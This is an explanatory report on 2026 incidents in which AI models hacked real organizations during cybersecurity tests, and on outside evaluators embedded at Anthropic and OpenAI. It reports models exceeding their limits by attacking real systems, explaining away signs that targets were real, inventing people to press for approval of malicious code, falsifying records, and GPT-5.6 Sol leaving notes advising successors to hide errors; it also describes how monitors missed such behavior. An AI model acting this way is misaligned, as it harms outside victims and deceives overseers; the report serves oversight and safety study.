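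Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later Anthropic assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

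The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered tests that its first search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, again in an environment that Irregular had built. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

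OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar trouble with Irregular's tests. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. A spokesperson told Axios that the test had used "reduced safeguards" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The next day, Meta confirmed an incident of its own. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered and changed a company's systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

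### Who accepted responsibility

Meta blamed the internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta also said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). But Huo called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), and Meta did not specify in its quoted remarks which safeguards it had switched off.

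Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also wrote that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the internet connection beforehand or reading the logs more carefully.

A person familiar with the OpenAI and Anthropic tests gave Axios a somewhat different explanation. This person said the test environments had internet access to make the results realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, "misconfiguration" is a little unfair to Irregular, because the mistake was in the arrangement between the companies. In either case, the developers supplied models with weakened safeguards without confirming what those models could reach.

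Anthropic also later placed more of the blame on its own models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe that their surroundings were simulated. After rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, and it called their behavior reckless. Anthropic's own checks before release had not indicated a risk of misbehavior this severe. Irregular shares responsibility for the open connection, but not for Claude's training.

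When several developers use the same outside tester, its mistakes can affect all of their models, a risk that internal testing does not carry. Mistakes in Irregular's tests affected four competing developers, and the mistake was nearly identical in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, which they allow it to do as a trusted tester. Both choices were common in tests of a model's maximum ability.

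In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent and these rates are rough guides at best.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects and that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

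On July 28, three days after the behavior began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the exercise. AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behavior. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Errors in its instructions also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules, though others misbehaved even with correct instructions.

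AISI is a well-staffed public body with no product to sell, so its incident suggests that independence and expertise are not enough to make a dangerous test safe.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic responded by suspending outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. The suspension lasted "several weeks", Reuters reported, but the company paused its internal tests only briefly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on August 31 that outside testing had resumed under new conditions. The conditions apply to every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them too.

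The pause was a sensible precaution, but for some weeks only Anthropic's staff could run such tests on its unreleased models. A developer that suspends outside access after every accident will leave outsiders unable to check its work when people have most reason to doubt it. Anthropic partly made up for this by asking METR to investigate. Their agreement gives METR access to test records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The investigation will initially last eight weeks.

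### The attacks on METR

In the incidents so far, models attacked outsiders. An evaluator can also lose what a developer has entrusted to it, and METR came close to doing so in 2026. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, August 2026) describes two incidents.

In March, attackers stole a key that let METR's staff use publicly available models. A researcher had put it on a personal server outside METR's own systems, and a faulty application exposed the server to the internet. The thieves used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its tests often use large amounts of computing power and sometimes produce strange errors. It also received no bill for the usage and could not set a spending limit on the key. The thieves did not get any confidential models or data because the researcher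 had no access to them.

In May, attackers apparently seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to deceive its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished test results through a flaw in a public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from less sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some outputs from confidential ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

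METR believes that the attackers never found the flaw and obtained no confidential data. To read the sensitive records, they would have had to discover the flaw, identify the right files and download them without causing any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft. Outsiders otherwise have to rely on METR's account, much as METR has to rely on a developer's account of its training records.

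The March theft came a month after METR published *How We Protect Confidential Information*, its account of its safeguards. Even when an evaluator has good rules, an employee can still put a key in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. Anthropic, by comparison, temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. Developers can reasonably worry about entrusting secrets to an organization with far fewer people to protect them.

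### Whether outsiders are less safe

Some of this evidence counts against outsiders. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, and a search of hundreds of millions of other records found nothing comparable. Anthropic admitted that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Dividing a test between two organizations can also lead to errors, because each may assume the other has closed the connection.

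None of these organizations reported losing a model's weights in 2026, but Hurel and colleagues cite an earlier loss. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

However, the largest attack of the year happened during a developer's own test, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also found that its models had made use of configuration errors in its internal test environments, though without compromising any outside system. METR also lists weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring. Developers' own employees can steal from them too. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing centers.

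Nobody has published how many comparable tests developers and outsiders run, so these incidents can't show which group has the higher accident rate. AISI noticed its incident relatively quickly, in three days. Anthropic took roughly three months to discover its April incident and seven to discover the one from January. OpenAI learned that it had attacked Hugging Face only when it contacted the company.

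The known causes also have little to do with who employed the testers. In the Anthropic and AISI incidents, people told a capable model to attack something, weakened its safeguards and left it able to reach the internet, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene. Much the same was true of OpenAI's test, although the company had tried to isolate its agents. Having developers run all such tests themselves would remove the confusion between companies but leave most of the danger. That danger is also a poor reason to exclude other auditors, since METR, for example, can read a risk report or interview staff without running a model that attacks anything.

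### Securing outside access

Hurel and colleagues published a scheme for secure outside access in May, two months before these incidents came to light. They based it on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. Its central tool is a matrix that rates each kind of access by how much it contributes to each security risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. For example, reading a model's internals rates high for theft, while ordinary queries rate medium because someone could use many answers to train a copy. Permission to change the internals rates high for tampering. The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

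A developer can then choose precautions to match. They fall into a fairly natural order.

Developers vet evaluators before granting access by checking their security and screening the people who will do the work. METR, an outside evaluator, also runs its own background and reference checks and trains each new employee individually with mock questions designed to draw out secrets. Vetting protects against careless or dishonest evaluators, but strict requirements favor large organizations. A university team might know more about a particular danger but be unable to afford the necessary security.

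Tiered credentials give each person only the access their task requires, and that access expires automatically when the work ends. METR (2026) divides information into six levels of confidentiality. It refers to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is, and only the researchers testing that model can see its answers. Tiering can work well, as it did in the March theft, when the stolen key gave access to nothing confidential. But tiers don't protect a sensitive file once someone puts it in the wrong one, as happened in the May incident.

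**On-site rooms.** A developer can have evaluators work with the most sensitive material in a room at its offices, on machines it controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend technical equivalents, including environments that block data exports and secure hardware that protects the weights while an evaluator runs an analysis. Both arrangements make it harder to steal or accidentally leak a model. But evaluators then depend on the developer for equipment and perhaps for permission to take their notes home, so they need to agree with it beforehand on what they may keep.

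**Isolated environments.** A locked room protects the developer's secrets, but if the model inside can reach the internet, the room does little to protect people outside. Hurel and colleagues focus on people who misuse access or make mistakes, and largely set aside models that misbehave on their own. Anthropic's August conditions help fill this gap. By default, a hacking test must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment, and confirm that the task is solvable. The instructions should then tell the model what it may and may not do, for example "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, when "You do not have internet access" would be false.

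**Logging.** Hurel and colleagues recommend recording each evaluator's sessions and reviewing unusual patterns of queries. METR collects logs from most of its systems and escalates any alert still unresolved after 12 hours. Logs read months later cannot stop an attack, so Anthropic now also requires a monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model goes beyond its task, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Monitoring reasoning alone is not enough. Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterward, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

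Logging makes evaluators less independent, a drawback that people arguing for tighter security tend to overlook. A record of an evaluator's queries reveals what she suspects, and a developer could use it to prepare its answers or correct a fault before she reports it. One compromise would be to let the developer's security staff see the logs during an audit but keep the logs from the team whose model is under review.

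Contracts should also cover what happens when these precautions fail. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and developers to agree in advance how to notify each other of a breach. The companies whose systems Claude and Gemini entered had no such contract, and some learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic contacted them. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Such rules could cover both a developer's own tests and its contractors' tests.

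## Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators

In August, Anthropic set conditions for hacking tests, which outsiders can run remotely. In September, it promised to let evaluators work inside the company as well. It then had to decide what they could see, what they could publish, and how to stop them from sharing its secrets with competitors.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the promise on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a large group of agents could behave. He feared that a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

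Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Agreements to slow down would be hard to enforce without the evaluators. A developer has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, and it can't tell from their public products what they are training. An evaluator inside a rival company could find out. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects voluntary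 standards to work better if permanent evaluators can verify them.

He committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require other developers to do the same. OpenAI soon promised similar access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

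Others doubted that a developer should design its own oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Embedded evaluators only partly answer this objection. They could expose a broken promise, but Anthropic chooses them and writes the promises they check.

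### What the evaluators asked for

On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". It later had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to AFP, the letter sets three minimum conditions for an evaluating organization. No frontier AI company should own or govern it, it should do no other significant business with such companies, and it should accept no payment that depends on its findings.

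Reuters reported that the letter also asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Retaliation could simply mean losing access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR published its own proposal on October 14, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

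### The argument over publication

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic's existing agreements gave evaluators less freedom. Ten days after his essay, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

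Two people familiar with the negotiations over the new arrangement told Reuters that on October 5, OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted tight control over embedded evaluators' reports. Both companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. By October 8, according to one of these people, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without the company's approval.

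Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before already controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, and that only new firms' reports were subject to its approval. The final terms make the same distinction, so Anthropic may have accurately described the outcome of the talks, while Reuters' sources described their state a few days earlier. New firms still lack the editorial freedom that Amodei had promised.

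The evaluators had no law or agreed standard to appeal to. The White House Accord that Trump and several AI executives signed in late September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it.

### The three levels

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. The table combines Reuters' account with the one in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch story.

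| Level | Who is in it | What they see | Who approves publication | What Anthropic may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | In effect anything, since it can refuse approval |
| 2 | Nobody named at the announcement | More information than level 1 | The evaluator | Limited information; the evaluator may object publicly |
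| 3 | METR | Internal systems and staff, much as an employee would | The evaluator | Narrow categories of information; the evaluator may object publicly |

Anthropic's three levels are based on both access to a model and how far Anthropic trusts an evaluator to publish, whereas Charnock and colleagues' three levels are based on access alone. An evaluator at level 1 might in principle run more demanding tests than one at level 2 and still need permission to report the results.

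SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. A trial period is reasonable for an organization that is still learning how the models work and might reveal something dangerous by mistake, especially about biological weapons. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to write a review that Anthropic will like. If Anthropic refused to approve a critical report, the public might never learn it existed.

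### What METR's six staff can see

Six METR employees have Anthropic-issued laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. This extensive outside-the-box access is ongoing, so the six can look into a matter while employees still remember it.

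Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to METR. An earlier report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the same categories as grounds for redaction, but includes only "certain" architecture details. METR may therefore see some material in these categories that it can't publish.

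Customer data is the easiest of the three exclusions to defend, because people who type private information into Claude have not agreed to let METR read it. Excluding it may also take little away from an audit. In an August pilot, Anthropic let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford study how people use its products, through a system meant to protect users' privacy. Each group chose its own research questions, and Anthropic published aggregate data from the projects.

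Privileged information is mainly confidential communications with lawyers. Most companies would refuse to share it because sharing it could weaken their position in court. But a company could have its lawyers lead the inquiry into a serious incident and then treat much of the resulting record as privileged. METR would need the underlying logs and interviews to reconstruct what happened.

Model architecture is the design of the network, including the number of layers and how they connect. A rival could use this information to improve its own models. But a person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that the information companies guard most closely can also bear on a model's risks. For example, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might not think to check for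 this.

The exclusion may also restrict white-box tests, since raw activations reveal the number and size of a network's layers. Anthropic could avoid this problem by giving METR only a compressed summary of the activations, which was enough for Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors.

METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR (2026) had already assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions, and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, in its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. By objecting publicly, METR warns readers that something important may be missing, and it could embarrass the company. But nobody has the power to settle the dispute, so the text stays out if Anthropic refuses to restore it.

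The terms meet several of the evaluators' demands, including publication without approval and openness about redactions. Reuters does not mention a guarantee of private interviews or protection from retaliation.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI also worried that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. Company laptops make it harder to copy files, and METR limits which programs can run on its own computers. But an evaluator can reveal a secret without copying anything. Suppose she learns at one developer that an expensive training method failed. If researchers at a rival later tell her they plan to try it, even her lack of enthusiasm might reveal the result.

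One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators discussed two precautions: letting a developer's employees observe evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Observers might notice if an evaluator collects information she doesn't need. But like logs, they would also reveal her suspicions to the developer. Employees are also less likely to criticize their managers while a colleague listens. This problem looks worse after OpenAI's dismissals, which may already have made staff wary of talking to outsiders. METR's request for private interviews is hard to reconcile with constant observation. A developer could use observers only when evaluators handle its most sensitive files, which would keep interviews private.

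If a ban on serving two developers applied only to people and not to organizations, METR could place one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, but it would need many more specialists. Placing six people at each of the four companies that its Frontier Risk Report covered would take 24 people, about half of METR's January staff even on Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate. METR has since raised money to grow.

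Banning organizations from evaluating more than one developer would do far more damage. METR would have to choose one developer and leave the others to less experienced evaluators. It could hardly repeat its Frontier Risk Report, which drew on confidential information from four competing developers. Evaluators who have seen only one company would also find it hard to recognize when that company is unusually careless.

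Such a ban could also make capture more likely. An evaluator limited to one developer would lose all its access if the two fell out, whereas one that studies four would still have access to the other three. Large consulting firms would cope best because they could afford separate teams for separate clients. But they are also more likely to have other business with AI developers, which the researchers warn against in their letter.

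Anthropic does not appear to have banned evaluator organizations from working with other developers. METR published results from its work on OpenAI's monitoring systems on October 22, a week after the announcement. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, would work with other developers in similar roles. A ban on individuals would harm the field less, especially if it lasted only while an evaluator worked inside a developer, but she could still move to a rival the month after she left. A waiting period would help, but it would keep one of a small number of specialists away from other developers for longer.

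### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on September 18, the day the researchers' letter appeared. The evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would try to make the models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

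Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as an investment in AI safety. The combined $2 billion is therefore not necessarily a budget for auditing Anthropic.

Accenture is a listed company that no AI developer controls, and neither Accenture nor Anthropic has said that Accenture's pay depends on its findings. The letter's condition on commercial ties is harder for Accenture to meet. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they had announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide pointed out. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits if those businesses trust the models.

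The letter rules out only "significant" business, and the evaluation contract may be fairly small for Accenture. If Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's services, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But the contract could matter far more to Faculty, and a harsh report could also put the joint business group at risk. Marc Warner, who heads Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so he has reason to care about both. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it sold Enron both auditing and consulting.

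Accenture therefore seems to fail the condition on commercial ties, although this doesn't show that Faculty will soften its findings. Warner told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty has tested models for other developers, and Accenture has enough staff to expand the work quickly.

Anthropic defended the payments by saying the work was urgent. It said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, it plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. METR, for example, uses its own funds.

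David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That answers the charge that Anthropic pays for favorable reviews, but it doesn't address money from the company's investors or friendships with its employees.

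In September, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. By October 15, only METR, which Anthropic does not pay, had that level of access, and the evaluator that Anthropic pays had less. Reuters reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with less access and narrower publication rights, but did not specify Faculty's level of access.

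### Six people and the bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Like an examiner, an embedded evaluator can see how a company behaves between formal reviews and ask about a decision soon after someone makes it.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate and follow procedures that regulators have developed over decades. Krell argues that evaluators with employee-level access would also have as much to read as an employee, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. Six people who are also designing their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up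 with the reading. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, but regards it as a pilot and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's concern, since its three investigators could not read all the records of even one incident themselves. But a small team can still learn a good deal about routine conduct from random samples. Suppose METR checked 100 randomly chosen decisions about who could use a restricted model and found that none broke the rules. If 3 percent of all such decisions had broken them, the chance of this result would have been

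0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

so METR could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 3 percent. This method works poorly for rare disasters. If one decision in 1,000 was a serious breach, a sample of 100 would have only a 10 percent chance of including it. METR would also have to make sure that the list it sampled from was complete.

METR also differs from bank examiners in ways that more staff would not change. Regulators choose and employ bank examiners, whose authority comes from the law, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no comparable legal power to demand a document or order a change. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

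### Results so far

Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the public has seen little from them. As of November 23, METR's list of publications contained no report labeled as the work of the six embedded employees. METR did publish two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report after the announcement, on October 20 and November 5. The terms of the first review still gave Anthropic a veto.

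METR's 11-week study of AI acceleration at Anthropic, the basis of the second review, was separate from the new arrangement. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the study might not count as customer data, privileged information or model architecture. If the six employees gathered similar evidence, they might be able to publish more of it under the new terms. But the news reports list these categories as examples, so Anthropic may have reserved the right to remove other kinds of information.

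## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

METR's six employees at Anthropic have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI promised outsiders similar access in September, but the program it announced two months later gives them less.

### The pledge and the program

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his pledge on September 12, the day Amodei's essay appeared. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments.

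OpenAI was under political pressure by then. California sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented the program as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the company cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and suspected it was retreating from the pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge because it doesn't specify how much an assessor should see.

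The pilot still goes further than OpenAI's earlier outside testing. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since GPT-4, outsiders had tested early versions of models before release, usually for a particular ability such as hacking. The new assessments also cover models during training and internal use, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many safety researchers believe that outsiders based permanently at OpenAI could have prevented that attack. This is hard to know, since OpenAI's own staff failed to act on several warning signs.

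### What each assessor examines

Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, which let an assessor see when a behavior first appeared. The table combines details from ITPro, Mowshowitz, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright.

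| Assessor | Question | Access | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, some unreleased; relevant code, data and training records; monitoring systems; approved staff | The public, through two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behavior? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
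| METR | What misbehavior did OpenAI miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? Can its monitors catch such behavior? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; scope of the monitoring study still under discussion | OpenAI and, after redaction, the public |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? In 2027, how do the results affect release decisions? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI and, after redaction, the public |

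Apollo will send six people for four months but has not announced a start date. ITPro and Mother Jones give no team size or duration for the other three assessors.

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (IT之家), Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internal calculations of OpenAI's models during training to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses. This is white-box access to a closed frontier model. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that they had never seen an outside evaluator use such access. But Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so the public may learn relatively little from some of the deepest technical access in the pilot.

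### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is a good example of an audit scoped to specific claims. It concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to get around the rules and safeguards that keep it or its successors under human control. Apollo will assess whether the following claims are true:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
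- No model has attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

For the claim about training, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive records of the model's reasoning and the rewards it earned. An assessor could look for attempts in which the model hid a mistake or disabled a check, and compare their rewards with those for honest attempts. If the dishonest attempts earned more, training encouraged the behavior, even if nobody intended it. Apollo has a specific reason to look for this, because OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehavior from users.

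The claim about tests is harder to assess because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave better under observation. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were informative. But if Apollo's tests provoke no subversion, that alone won't establish how the models behave at work.

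One genuine case would disprove the claim about internal use, but proving it would require complete and accurate records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some of their records, so Apollo would need to read OpenAI's logs and also check how OpenAI produces and protects them.

If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, clean training records and monitors that flag nothing are weaker evidence that it behaved well. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection, so readers should be cautious about a reassuring result in the training report until they have seen the findings on detection.

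Apollo had been working toward this kind of audit before the announcement. The page for Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) summarizes an October 1 post on four claims that every safety case about scheming must make. Apollo wrote in the post that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify these claims. The claims in the pilot probably come from that post. If so, OpenAI accepted Apollo's questions more readily than its request for access.

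### The rules of the pilot

OpenAI and Apollo first agree on the claims, models and periods that Apollo will examine. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. That promise may be difficult to enforce, since the same training record could both embarrass the company and reveal a valuable method. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

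Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI, possibly under conditions like those in the test of OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research ran over the summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. If Apollo works under the same conditions, OpenAI's secrets will be fairly safe from copying, but its employees may find it hard to talk to an assessor unobserved.

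OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest names. The list helps the employees on it, because after the October dismissals they at least know they may talk to Apollo. But OpenAI can choose people who think well of its safety work or don't know about its failures.

Apollo can publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects readers from rumors and honest mistakes, and it makes OpenAI answerable for what it confirms. But it also lets OpenAI block any finding for which an employee's word is the only evidence. If OpenAI refuses to provide an attestation, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

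OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its written reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are better than those of the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions.

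Coverage by ITPro, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio mentions no procedure for resolving disputes over access or redactions. Apollo's main recourse seems to be to complain publicly. TecnoAndroid reported that Apollo considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. A public complaint might embarrass OpenAI into restoring a redacted passage, but it would work poorly if the disputed material were too secret to describe. A neutral reviewer with permission to read the full report could settle such a case.

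That coverage also does not mention rules on conflicts of interest or a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before assessors may take a job with a company they assessed. An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to assess it leniently now. Disclosure would let readers take such ties into account. A cooling-off period would delay the job, but a long one could discourage good people from becoming assessors.

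### When an unlisted employee approaches an assessor

Suppose an engineer who is not on OpenAI's list learns that a monitor was switched off for two days during training. She stops an Apollo researcher in the corridor and says she has something to tell him.

Under Apollo's terms, he must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak with people who are not on the list. It could approve the meeting, refuse it, or suggest a manager who knows less. Infobae reported that any follow-up about confidential information must also go through the company.

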